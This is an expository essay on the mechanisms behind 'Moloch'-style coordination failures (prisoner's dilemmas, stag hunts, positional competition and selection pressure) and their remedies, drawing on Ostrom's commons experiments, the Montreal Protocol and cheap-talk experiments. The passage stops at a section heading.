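# Different remedies for coordination failure, positional competition and selection pressure

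## The Moloch essay and the mechanisms it groups together

"Moloch" is a name for competitive processes that destroy things the competitors value. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the word this meaning in his July 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, and writers on economics, politics and artificial intelligence have used it since. For example, countries arm against each other and end up no safer, fishing fleets empty the waters they depend on, and firms drop good practices because their rivals have. Many readers take Moloch to be a colourful synonym for coordination failure, the economists' term for a group ending up worse off than it could be although each member acts sensibly. It is an open question whether such cases have enough in common for one kind of remedy to work on all of them.

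Suppose every firm in an industry has stopped testing its products properly. Perhaps skipping tests saves each firm money whatever its rivals do, even though every firm would rather all of them tested than none. A fine larger than the saving would bring the tests back. Or perhaps each firm would gladly test if the others did, since one firm's accident damages the reputation of all, and it stopped only because it came to believe the others had. Credible inspection reports would then bring the tests back without a fine. Or perhaps the firms were racing to be first to market, and each cut a month of testing, but they launched in the same order as they would have anyway. A minimum testing period would give them all that month back. Or perhaps no manager decided to cut testing, but the firms that had been careful from their founding had higher costs than the careless ones and closed, and the founders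 of new firms copied the survivors.

Inspection reports would solve the problem in the industry where firms had merely lost confidence in one another. They would not help where skipping tests is more profitable whatever rivals do, because a firm that learns its rivals are testing still saves money by not testing. Nor would they bring back the careful firms that have closed, unless customers read the reports and paid more for tested goods, which would change the kind of firm that survives. A heavy enough fine can help in all these industries, although racing firms may then look for something else to cut. But an authority has to detect the offence and collect the money, and competitors often have no such authority above them.

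### Alexander's essay

The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, the ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever has filled the world with prisons, smokestacks and asylums. Alexander asks why such things last if everybody hates them. His first example is an imaginary country with two rules: everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anybody who breaks either rule. No citizen wants these rules, but the first to stop following them would risk being killed.

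The essay gives fourteen numbered examples. It presents ten as intense competition: the prisoner's dilemma, a trick auction in which people bid ten dollars for a one-dollar bill, fish farms polluting a shared lake, rats on an overcrowded island, sweatshops, families who take a second job to afford a house near a good school, the spread of agriculture, arms races, cancer, and governments that cut taxes and regulation to attract businesses. In the other four (education, science, corporate welfare and the US Congress), some outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition, so the system keeps working tolerably but wastes a great deal.

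Alexander claims that one principle unites all of these. In a competition for some good X, competitors get the chance to sacrifice another value for more X. Those who do so prosper, while the rest die out. Eventually everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but the other value is gone, and the process continues until nothing is left to trade away. He names four things that have slowed it so far: spare resources, physical limits, the fact that markets and elections partly reward satisfying people, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three.

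Coordination, on his account, consists of agreements plus some mechanism to enforce them. Governments supply both, and so do guilds, schools and friends who shun a cheat. But governments also compete with each other, and the people inside them compete for office, so the institutions that are supposed to prevent these traps fall into traps themselves. His remedy is a "Gardener" over the entire universe, a superintelligent machine that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition permanently. This remedy depends heavily on grouping the cases together. It is natural to look for one remedy large enough for everything if a single principle drives all fourteen cases and every partial fix is subject to some larger competition. But if the cases have different mechanisms, much smaller remedies may work for some of them.

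### Payoffs and equilibrium

Game theorists describe the simplest conflicts of this kind with two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect, and four payoffs. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), R is the reward each gets if both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. Different orderings of the four payoffs make different games.

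A game is a prisoner's dilemma when its payoffs rank T, R, P, S from best to worst. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns T instead of R, and if the other player defects, it earns P instead of S, so defecting is better either way. Two players who reason like this each get P, when both could have had R.

Alexander's fish farm example is the same game with a thousand players. He had already used it in his *Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which Slate Star Codex reposted in 2017. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. When one farmer, Steve, switches his off, he earns $999 and the others earn $699, so they copy him. Once four hundred filters are off, Steve earns $600 and the farms still filtering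 earn $300. Steve proposes a pact to filter, and everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 until the rest desert it.

For one farm facing the other 999, T is $999, R is $700, P is zero and S is a loss of $299. The filter costs its owner $300 and saves him $1, so switching it off is worth $299 to him whatever anyone else does. Steve understands this by the end, but that does not help. Alexander's solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter.

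A Nash equilibrium is an outcome from which no player gains by changing course alone. The only one in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. In the Encyclopedia's version of the stag hunt, two hunters who catch a stag together get 4 each, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 3, and one who waits for the stag alone gets 0. This game has two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. (T and P tie at 3 here. The usual ordering, R, T, P, S, puts T a little higher, but the equilibria are the same.) A hunter should stay for the stag if he thinks the chance that his partner will stay is more than three in four. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the stag hunt as needing trust and assurance, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the incentive to defect remains however much the players trust each other.

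*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines greed as T minus R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear as P minus S, the loss from cooperating alone. Both terms refer only to payoffs, not to feelings. In the prisoner's dilemma both are positive, and on the lake each comes to $299. In the stag hunt above, fear is 3 and greed is minus 1. Good information about the other side can dispel fear, but where greed is also positive, it leaves greed unchanged.

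In both games, everybody would leave the bad outcome if all could leave together. Many real disputes lack this feature, and plenty of bad arrangements last because somebody likes them. Alexander put American corporate welfare at around $100 billion a year, and the companies that receive the money have no wish to coordinate to end it. Richard Ngo's dialogue *Meditations on Mot* disputes that a single name for all these failures explains anything. A reader commenting on it distinguished equilibria that no individual wants from equilibria that only a minority wants. Ending the second kind takes a political victory or compensation for the losers, because assurance and voluntary pacts don't help when a minority wants to keep the arrangement.

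Competitors may even prefer the outcome that outsiders deplore. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players race to develop AI and choose safe or unsafe work in every round. A player who works unsafely scores 2.4 if the other is safe (T) and 2 if the other is also unsafe (P). A player who works safely scores 1 if the other is also safe (R) and 0.6 if the other is unsafe (S). Unsafe work scores more whatever the other player does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but here two unsafe players also do better in the round than two safe ones, which game theorists call deadlock. The experiment adds a risk that a player who always works unsafely loses everything. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping the loss, so mutual safety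 is better for them only if the risk exceeds about 13 per cent. The designers chose these numbers, so they are not estimates for real laboratories, but the structure matters for any remedy. Below the threshold, the two racers have no reason to want a safety pact, and pressure for safety would have to come from somebody else.

### Choice and replacement

The order of the four payoffs determines what a rational player would do, but it doesn't show whether anyone is making a decision. Behaviour in a population can change because its members change their minds, or because some kinds of firm, animal or cell disappear while others multiply. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses these processes separately. In repeated games, a player can reward or punish what the other did earlier, while in evolutionary games, those with higher payoffs "reproduce" faster.

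Jonah Wilberg's *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2025) works through the evolutionary case. Imagine a very large population of cooperators and defectors, each with a fixed strategy, who meet in random pairs, play a prisoner's dilemma and multiply in proportion to their payoffs. Write x for the share of cooperators. A cooperator averages xR + (1 − x)S and a defector averages xT + (1 − x)P. Each type's share grows if it does better than the population average and shrinks if it does worse, and a little algebra turns this into:

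change in x = −x(1 − x) × [x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)]

The square bracket contains greed and fear, weighted by how often a player meets each type. Both are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so x falls from any starting point between 0 and 1. A population of only cooperators stays as it is until a defector appears. Eventually everyone defects and earns P, although the original cooperators earned R, and this happens without anyone making a choice.

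The same equation gives a different result for the stag hunt. With the hunters' payoffs the bracket becomes 3 − 4x, so stag hunters die out if they start below three-quarters of the population and take over if they start above it. The hunter deciding what to hunt had the same threshold, but it applied to his confidence in his partner rather than to the share of stag hunters in a population. Since no hunter in this population can change what he hunts, speeches about mutual trust cannot raise that share, but bringing in more stag hunters can.

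To understand a case, we therefore need to know both how the payoffs are ordered and whether behaviour changes by choice or by replacement. A promise works only if the person making it can keep it. A penalty can work either way, by persuading defectors to change or by making them rarer, but under replacement it must be large enough to determine which types survive. Most industries combine choice and replacement, since managers choose and bankruptcy then removes some of those who chose unprofitably.

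In positional competition, payoffs depend on how people perform relative to one another. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Moloch* (2023) gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with their colleagues, while the amount of grant money stays fixed. Suppose two of them compete for a grant worth 10, extra effort lowers a scientist's payoff by 3, the harder worker wins, and equal effort gives each an even chance. Then T is 7, R is 5, P is 2 and S is 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in the lake example, extra effort by both leaves each with the same chance of winning. The scientists as a group therefore lose nothing under a cap on effort, though each would still gain by breaking it.

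### Sorting the examples

These tools sort Alexander's examples into rough groups. The fish farms belong with the prisoner's dilemma, and so, more loosely, does Congress, where each member wins favours for one district at the expense of the others. The clearest stag hunt is the country of electric shocks, which he leaves off the numbered list. No citizen there would want to go on enforcing the rules if everyone else stopped. Part of the science example belongs in the same group, because Alexander writes that researchers have no reason to adopt better statistical methods alone but would do so if everybody else did. For journals, though, greed is positive, as in the prisoner's dilemma, because one that kept printing only spectacular findings would keep an edge over its reformed rivals.

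The second jobs are a case of positional competition, since by Alexander's account every family would still get the same house if none of them took a second job. The rats, the cancer cells and the spread of farming are cases of selection. Sweatshops are mostly selection too, though an owner who wants to pay more but is afraid to is also making a choice.

Several examples do not fit neatly under one mechanism. The dollar auction is a contest for rank, but the auctioneer profits from it and the bidders are trapped largely by bids they have already made. Governments choose to undercut each other on tax, but Alexander adds that those who refuse lose office to more compliant successors, which is replacement. Corporate welfare has beneficiaries. In education, students compete for rank through their degrees, while employers keep a hiring habit that none of them would gain by dropping alone. Arms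 races are the hardest to classify. Alexander's reason for arming is that a weak country risks invasion, which is fear in the payoff sense. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if each country would rather be the only one armed than have nobody armed. If each would prefer that nobody armed, it is a stag hunt, and reliable inspection might be enough to end it. Alexander does not say which preference countries have.

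Wilberg argues that even the plain prisoner's dilemma, Alexander's own first example, does not satisfy Alexander's principle, because nobody in it becomes more competitive or dies out, and no process continues until things cannot get worse. He concludes that the rats, capitalism and cancer are the core of the idea and that the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma is its best model, though he grants that no single model would fit the whole list. He is right about the wording of the principle. But his reading would turn the lake, the shocks and the second jobs into side issues, even though these are the cases in which people could change course immediately if they had the right rule or the right information.

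If the remedy depends on the mechanism, the two should pair up roughly as follows. This is a hypothesis, and it may fail for cases like the arms race, which could fit three of the rows at once.

| Mechanism | What keeps it going | Candidate remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting pays whatever the others do | An enforceable agreement that changes the payoffs |
| Stag hunt | Each side doubts that the others will cooperate | Assurance, with verification to support it |
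| Positional competition | Rewards go by rank, so one competitor's extra effort forces the others to match it | A limit on the contest that binds everyone |
| Selection pressure | Types that give up the value survive or spread faster | A change in what decides survival |
| Any of the above | Nobody stands above the competitors | A single dominant actor, such as Alexander's Gardener |

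## Prisoner's dilemmas and enforceable agreements

Every farmer on the polluted lake except Mike signed Steve's pact, and nobody could make Mike run his filter. Better information would not have helped. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. A player who is certain that the other will cooperate still gets more by defecting, so an inspector who reported truthfully on both players would change neither choice. Exchanging promises would not change them either, as long as breaking a promise carries no penalty. Somebody has to change the payoffs to get cooperation.

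### The size of the penalty

Suppose an authority sometimes catches defectors and fines them. A player who goes by averages considers the expected penalty, f, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine. For example, a fine of 20 with a one-in-ten chance of detection gives an f of 2. Defecting on a cooperator now brings 5 − f, and mutual defection brings each player 1 − f. Greed (the gain from exploiting a cooperator) falls from 2 to 2 − f, and fear (the loss from cooperating alone) falls from 1 to 1 − f.

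If f is below 1, greed and fear both stay positive, so each player still does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both end up worse off than before, because they keep defecting and now pay fines for it.

If the penalty f is between 1 and 2, fear turns negative but greed does not. With f at 1.5, defecting on a cooperator brings 3.5, mutual cooperation 3, cooperating alone 0 and mutual defection −0.5. This is the game of chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is worse for both than swerving. Each player's best move is the opposite of the other's, so in a stable outcome one player may cooperate while the other exploits him, and each wants to commit to defecting first. In the population of fixed types described by the replacement equation, the share of cooperators settles at f − 1. A penalty of 1.2 keeps a fifth of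 the population cooperative, and a penalty of 1.8 keeps four-fifths.

Once the fine f is above 2, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does. The authority then collects few fines, because few players defect.

The middle range looks different if T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but greed is 1 and fear is 2, so a penalty of 1.5 removes the greed and leaves 0.5 of the fear. Mutual cooperation then brings 3, defecting on a cooperator 2.5, mutual defection 0.5 and cooperating alone 0, which is the order of a stag hunt. Partial enforcement can therefore turn a problem of incentives into a problem of assurance, in which both players would keep a pact if each thought the other at least 50% likely to keep it. A regulator who introduced such a fine and saw no change might conclude that fines do not work, when the players only lack confidence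 in each other.

A penalty is enough by itself only if it exceeds both greed and fear, and the middle range begins at the smaller of the two. On the lake, both are $299 a month, so there is no middle range. An expected penalty of $298 a month changes nothing, while one of $300 makes every farmer filter. If inspectors catch a polluter in one month out of ten, the fine has to be more than $2,990.

### Repeated play

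Competitors with no authority above them can sometimes punish defection by withdrawing future cooperation, which has the same effect as a fine but needs no court. Suppose that after each round there is a chance w that the same two players meet again, and that each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. With the original payoffs, a player who defects gains T − R, or 2, at once. In every later round he gets P instead of R and so loses 2, and he can expect w/(1 − w) later rounds. The expected loss outweighs the gain if w is above 0.5. For any prisoner's dilemma, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

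Permanent retaliation is harsh, but a milder rule sustains cooperation only if the game is likely to last longer. A player using tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move, so he forgives a defector as soon as the defector cooperates again. His opponent could defect every other round, which is profitable with these payoffs unless w is above two-thirds. Mutual defection also remains possible in a repeated game, because the best reply to somebody who always defects is still to defect. The players therefore have to start by cooperating, or one of them has to risk a bad round to find out whether the other will follow.

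Repetition also fails altogether in some conditions. If both players know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect then anyway, neither can use the last round to punish defection in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Repetition also fails when a competitor can bankrupt or conquer the other in a single move, because it need not worry about retaliation. A prize that is very large but not decisive raises the threshold for w, to about 0.9 when T is 20. Hidden defection raises it too. If the other player notices only one defection in four, the expected loss from retaliation shrinks to a quarter and w has to be above 0.8.

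Retaliation is also harder to target in large groups. If Steve switches off his filter to punish Mike, he harms 998 other farmers too. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, draw the same contrast between trade and the climate. Trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a country that faces a new tariff can retaliate against the country that imposed it. Emissions affect everyone, so a country that pollutes in protest cannot limit the harm to the offender. In their view, this is why countries find it easier to cooperate on trade.

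### The commons experiments

Thomas Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this claim in a laboratory in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. In each round, each member of an eight-person group received 10 or 25 tokens and divided them between two uses. One paid a fixed five cents per token. The other was a common pool, like a fishery, in which the return per token fell as the group put more in. Players who cared only about their own earnings would have put 8 tokens each into the pool, or 64 in all, but the group would have earned the most with 36. In the basic version, players could not talk and saw only the group's total. The researchers then let players talk, pay a small fee to fine another player, or do both.

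Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarised the results. The percentages are shares of the most the group could have earned.

| What the players could do | Tokens each | Earnings | Rate of defection from agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 10 | 37% | no agreements |
| Neither talk nor fine | 25 | −3% | no agreements |
| Talk before every round | 10 | nearly 100% | 5% |
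| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Fine each other, no talk | 25 | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the gain | no agreements |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | not given |
| Discuss and adopt their own fines | 25 | 93% | 4% |
| Discuss fines but fail to agree | 25 | 56% | 42% |

Talk worked far better than the standard theory predicts. The players decided anonymously and nobody enforced their agreements, so each could have promised restraint and then taken more, but most kept their word. When the others could tell from the total that somebody had cheated, they scolded the unknown culprit ("some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon"), and the cheaters tended to go back to the agreed amount. These people were evidently reluctant to break a promise, and this reluctance, which the payoff table left out, deterred cheating as a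 small fine would. It was not always enough. Players with 25 tokens could gain more by cheating, and they cheated more than twice as often.

Fines had disappointing results when players could not talk. Players paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents to impose a fine of 10 to 80 cents, and they did so often, though theory predicts they never would. Most fines went to people who had taken too much, but some players who had been fined retaliated against those who had taken least, whom they suspected of fining them. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports that in a later experiment, published in *Science* that year, talking raised groups' earnings from a simulated resource but costly fines alone did not.

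The best results came from groups that wrote their own rules, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 93 and 56 per cent suggests. Only six groups had this option, and they chose for themselves whether to adopt a covenant. Four did and two did not. Groups that can agree on fines may have cooperated fairly well anyway. The comparison between fines alone and one conversation followed by fines is cleaner, because the experimenters decided who could talk.

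Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis put a similar choice to Colombian villagers who lived off local forests. The villagers decided how much time to spend harvesting trees in an imaginary forest. In five villages they could talk to each other. In five others they could not, but a rule limited each person to the amount that was best for the group, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection per round and a penalty for anyone over the limit. The villagers under the rule took more than those who had no rule and could talk. With inspection that rare, the penalty arithmetic gives a small f. Other researchers have found that an outside rule can also crowd out voluntary restraint. When people who used to hold back from a sense of obligation start to treat the fine as a price, a weak fine may be worse than none.

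### Enforcement by the users

Outside the laboratory, Ostrom and her colleagues collected case studies of irrigation systems, forests, fisheries and groundwater basins around the world. Many had survived for a long time without a state enforcing their rules. The long-lasting systems shared features that the failed ones lacked. Users knew who had a right to the resource, and most people subject to the rules could take part in changing them. Monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Penalties were light for a first offence and heavier for repeated ones. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed more than a hundred studies that had tested a list of such features, and about two-thirds supported it.

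A tiny first penalty can be consistent with the rule that f must exceed both greed and fear, because it is only part of what an offender can expect to lose. He learns from it that somebody is watching and that the next penalty will be larger, and in a village he also loses some of his reputation. A small penalty is lenient towards people who broke a rule by mistake or in a bad year, and it reassures everybody else. Most users in these systems are willing to restrain themselves as long as others do, and Ostrom argues that punishing violations keeps them willing, so enforcement here is hard to separate from assurance.

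Monitoring seems to matter more than the severity of the law. Gibson, Williams and Ostrom compared 178 groups of forest users and found that forests were denser where the users monitored more, regardless of how formally the group was organised or how much it depended on the forest. Monitoring broke down in many developing countries that nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. The old local rules lost their legal force, and the governments had neither the money nor the staff to keep watch. The forests legally belonged to the state and the fine was still in the statute book, but the chance of detection had fallen so low that in practice anyone could cut them.

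These findings come from places where people know one another, expect to stay, and can see what their neighbours take. They refute the idea that competitors in a prisoner's dilemma always need an outside ruler, but they don't show that insiders can always govern themselves. Ostrom wanted larger bodies to manage global resources and handle conflicts between local groups. Countries sharing one atmosphere have few of the villagers' advantages.

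### The Montreal Protocol

One treaty between states imposed something close to a fine. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up the chemicals, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. UNEP's *Article 4*, a section of the treaty, counters this by restricting trade with countries outside it. From January 1990, members had to stop importing the main CFCs from outsiders, and from January 1993 they had to stop exporting to them. A ban on importing listed products that contained CFCs, such as car air conditioners, came next. Outsiders that met the treaty's limits and reported their data could apply for an exemption, so a country could avoid the penalty without joining.

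The treaty also anticipated a ban on goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them. A panel of experts advised against it in 1993, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). Electronics makers, for example, used CFCs as solvents that left no detectable trace in the finished product, so inspectors could not have enforced the ban on such goods.

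But the mere prospect of such a ban seems to have had some effect. South Korea was expanding its CFC production, from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty put its access to American and European markets at risk. It joined in 1992. Each new member also shrank the market open to outsiders, so staying out became more costly as more countries joined.

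The effect of the trade bans is hard to determine, and OECD analysts considered it impossible to separate from the effect of financial help. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, although the bans were already in the text. India and China said they would join only if they received adequate financial help. The members then set up a fund with $240 million for its first three years, part of it specifically for those two countries. Membership rose quickly afterwards and had reached 163 countries by 1997. According to Brack, some negotiators thought the main purpose of the bans was to bring countries in, while others thought it was to stop CFC factories from moving abroad.

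Inside the treaty, enforcement was much gentler. A committee looked into members that missed their targets, mostly to find them help. Russia was in breach in 1996, and smugglers moved about 20,000 tonnes of the chemicals a year. The economist Scott Barrett thinks this is the right place to be lenient. Barrett (1998) argues that international cooperation is limited by the difficulty of deterring free-riders rather than of enforcing compliance. A country that faces a harsh penalty for breaking a treaty can stay out of it or leave, so a penalty for staying out has to come first.

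Even a penalty for staying out may not be enough. Barrett and Dannenberg model countries that make free trade conditional on contributing to a global public good. If the countries outside the agreement cannot retaliate, the combined game may remain a prisoner's dilemma, become chicken or a game like the stag hunt with one good and one bad equilibrium, or make contributing the best choice for everybody. If they can retaliate, which is the realistic case, only the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt-like game are possible. At best, the penalty then produces the stag hunt-like game, which is the middle range described earlier, and only if free trade with everyone is worth more to a country than free-riding.

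Students then played the two-equilibrium game in groups of five. Each student could keep 5 points or give them up so that all five, including the giver, received 2. A student who contributed therefore lost 3 points on balance, but each student would have 10 points if everybody contributed and only 5 if nobody did. The groups could vote to link this choice to trade, so that contributors traded freely only with other contributors. With the link, when trade was worth a lot, a student gained by contributing if at least three of the other four did. When trade was worth little, a student gained only if all four did.

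Under one voting rule, a single vote could impose the link on everyone. With valuable trade, 19 of the 20 groups tried it and 15 of them coordinated well. With less valuable trade, all 20 groups tried it but fewer than half succeeded. Under the other rule, the link took effect only if three members voted for it (four when trade was worth less), and those who had voted for it had to contribute. Three-quarters of the groups with less valuable trade then adopted it, and these succeeded. Treaties commonly include a similar clause, under which the obligations take effect only after a minimum number of countries has ratified. The clause removes the risk of being the only one to keep the agreement, and Barrett and Dannenberg believe it did so for the Montreal Protocol.

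Other environmental treaties use similar devices. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note on a possible treaty against plastic pollution, cites the agreements on endangered species and hazardous waste as well as the Montreal Protocol.

### Who pays for the punishment

Somebody has to impose all these penalties, and that costs money. Suppose it costs $50 a month to watch Mike and fine him when he pollutes. If Mike then filters, every farm on the lake gains $1 a month. The other 999 farms together gain $999, so the policing is worth it for them as a group, but no single farmer would pay $50 to gain $1. Each farmer would like somebody else to punish Mike. Ostrom calls the same problem in rule-making a second-level dilemma, since designing good rules takes effort and benefits even those who didn't help. One objection to enforceable agreements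 is therefore that if the first dilemma needs an enforcer, so does the second, and enforcement only replaces one dilemma with another.

Enforcement does have to be paid for, but the second dilemma can be much smaller than the first. If the 999 farmers share the $50, each owes about five cents a month. A farmer who refuses to pay saves five cents, compared with $299 for one who switches off his filter. Mild disapproval or a habit of paying dues could easily be enough to make a farmer pay five cents, and an association can refuse its other services to members who don't pay. The chain of dilemmas may go on forever in theory, but the stakes soon become too small for anyone to bother cheating.

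There is also evidence that people punish others even when it doesn't pay. Players in the commons experiments spent their own money on fining others, and the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work lists many people's willingness to bear private costs to sanction free-riders among her major findings. But the same willingness led to the blind revenge, and the fines used up whatever they had gained. It is also not obvious that finance ministries or company boards feel the indignation of a cheated villager.

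The cost of punishment rises with the number of defectors. Policing one polluter costs the lake $50 a month, but policing a thousand would cost $50,000, and no cooperators would be left to pay it. This fits the result of a mathematical model in *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, in which institutions do best by paying cooperators while they are few and switching to punishing defectors once cooperation reaches a certain level. The Montreal Protocol combined rewards and punishment in a similar way. Its fund brought in India and China, and its trade bans then left nearly every other country better off inside the treaty. The same paper concedes that punishment is very hard to implement in international agreements.

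A last reply is to choose punishments that benefit the punisher. A country that puts a tariff on an outsider's goods can gain from it, at least until the outsider responds, and a CFC manufacturer inside the Montreal Protocol had commercial reasons to want rivals outside it kept from the market. But the outsider can gain from a tariff too. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed a "climate club" whose members would tax imports from non-members, and his analysis assumes that all countries agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg object that nobody would believe such a promise, because a country refrains from imposing tariffs only if it expects restraint in return. Barrett (2008) had already warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

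The difficulty of punishing a defector depends a great deal on who the defector is. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people between them, were still outside the Montreal Protocol, and they could do little harm to the rest. The United States or the European Community could have done much more, and a treaty among the leading AI powers would have to deter states of that size. A group can share the burden of fining one small polluter, but when the defector can retaliate strongly, each member has a strong reason to wait for another to act first.

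## Stag hunts, assurance and verification

In a stag hunt, a player who knows that the other will cooperate has no reason to cheat. Groups still fail because players are rarely sure that the others will cooperate. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, a clause that suspended a treaty until enough countries had ratified it helped students cooperate. The clause punished nobody, but it could help because a trade penalty had already turned the game into something like a stag hunt.

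Let R be 4, T 3, P 2 and S 0. A player who is certain of his partner gets 4 by cooperating and only 3 by defecting. But if he cooperates alone he gets 0, when he could have had 2. Write p for his estimate of the chance that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating brings him 4p on average, and defecting brings 3p + 2(1 − p). For any payoffs, cooperating is the better bet if

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

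The left side is what he gains by cooperating with a cooperator, weighted by its likelihood. The right side is what he loses by cooperating alone, weighted the same way. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

Suppose that, compared with defecting, a player gains 1 if both cooperate and loses 2 if he cooperates alone. Cooperating is then worthwhile only if he thinks the other player is more than 2/(1 + 2), or two-thirds, likely to cooperate. If each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to cooperate, both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Each then has fresh evidence that he was right to be careful.

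In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article on relations between states, Jervis (1978) points out that a hunter may suspect his partner misunderstands the game, cannot resist a passing rabbit, or distrusts a third hunter. If he voices this suspicion, the others will expect him to leave and so have a reason to leave first.

### Large groups

Some stag hunts succeed only if everyone takes part. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment on this situation with groups of 14 to 16 students. In each round, every student chose an effort level from 1 to 7. Each earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each got $1.30. If everyone chose 1, each got 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose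 1 got 10 cents. The students could not talk, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest number.

Nobody could gain by undercutting the others, and everyone could see that 7 was the best level for the group. But the students' first choices varied widely, and within ten rounds 72 per cent of them were choosing 1. When students played the same game in fixed pairs, 90 per cent were choosing 7 within seven rounds.

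The threshold explains much of the difference. A student who expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1 should choose 7 if he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that nobody will choose 1. He therefore needs to be just over 50 per cent confident in a single partner, but over 95 per cent confident in each of 14 others who choose independently. Group size was not the only factor, since the choices of pairs who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, suggests that only the students in fixed pairs were trying to influence what their partner would do later.

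The same researchers also ran a game in which pay depended on the group's median choice, so one timid player could not ruin the round for everyone. Groups of nine settled close to their first median and stayed there, rather than moving to the lowest or highest choice.

### Cheap talk

The obvious remedy is to let people talk. In *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992), Cooper, DeJong and colleagues let players make non-binding announcements of their intended moves before a two-player stag hunt. Almost no pairs reached the good outcome without announcements, compared with 53 per cent when one player could send a message and 91 per cent when both could.

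Ellingsen and Östling's *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* offers a possible explanation for why players coordinate better when both can send a message than when only one can. It assumes that some players reason only one step ahead, expecting their partner to choose at random unless he tells them what he will do. If only such a player can send a message, he hears nothing to reassure him, so he announces the safe choice and makes it. If both can, he may hear his partner announce the risky choice and then make it too.

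The game theorist Robert Aumann objected that such messages may be uninformative. In his example R is 9, T is 8, P is 7 and S is 0. A player who has already decided to defect gets 8 if his partner cooperates and 7 if he doesn't, so he wants his partner to cooperate. He will promise to cooperate whatever he intends, so his partner learns nothing from the promise. The argument applies whenever T is greater than P, as it normally is in a stag hunt. In the game Cooper and his co-authors used, defecting gave the same payoff whatever the partner did, so a player who planned to defect had no motive to lie.

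Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, compared a game in which players had a motive to lie about their intentions with one in which they did not. Players promised to cooperate about equally often in both, but their partners believed them much less when there was a motive to lie. Ellingsen and Östling collect the results of this and other experiments, including those of Burton, Loomes and Sefton and of Duffy and Feltovich. The figures are the shares of play that reached the good outcome.

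| Experiment | No messages | One-way | Two-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 0% | 53% | 91% |
| Clark and colleagues, no motive to lie | 2% | not tested | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, motive to lie | not given | not tested | 19% |
| Burton, Loomes and Sefton | not given | 52% | 34% |
| Duffy and Feltovich | 61% | 84% | not tested |
| Charness | not given | 86% | not tested |

Charness's result, from *A Test of Aumann's Conjecture*, goes against Aumann because the game gave players a motive to lie. The order of choosing and sending a message may matter. A player who has already decided to defect will lie without hesitation. In Charness's experiment the message came first, and a player who has just written that he will cooperate may then do so. Talk therefore often helps, but how much depends on details of the payoffs and procedure that negotiators outside a laboratory seldom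 control. In large groups, talk seems to work only if everyone sends a message and everyone knows what all the messages were.

In Ellingsen and Östling's model, messages have no effect unless players have at least a slight preference for telling the truth. Most of Ostrom's subjects evidently had such a preference.

### Raising confidence and lowering the threshold

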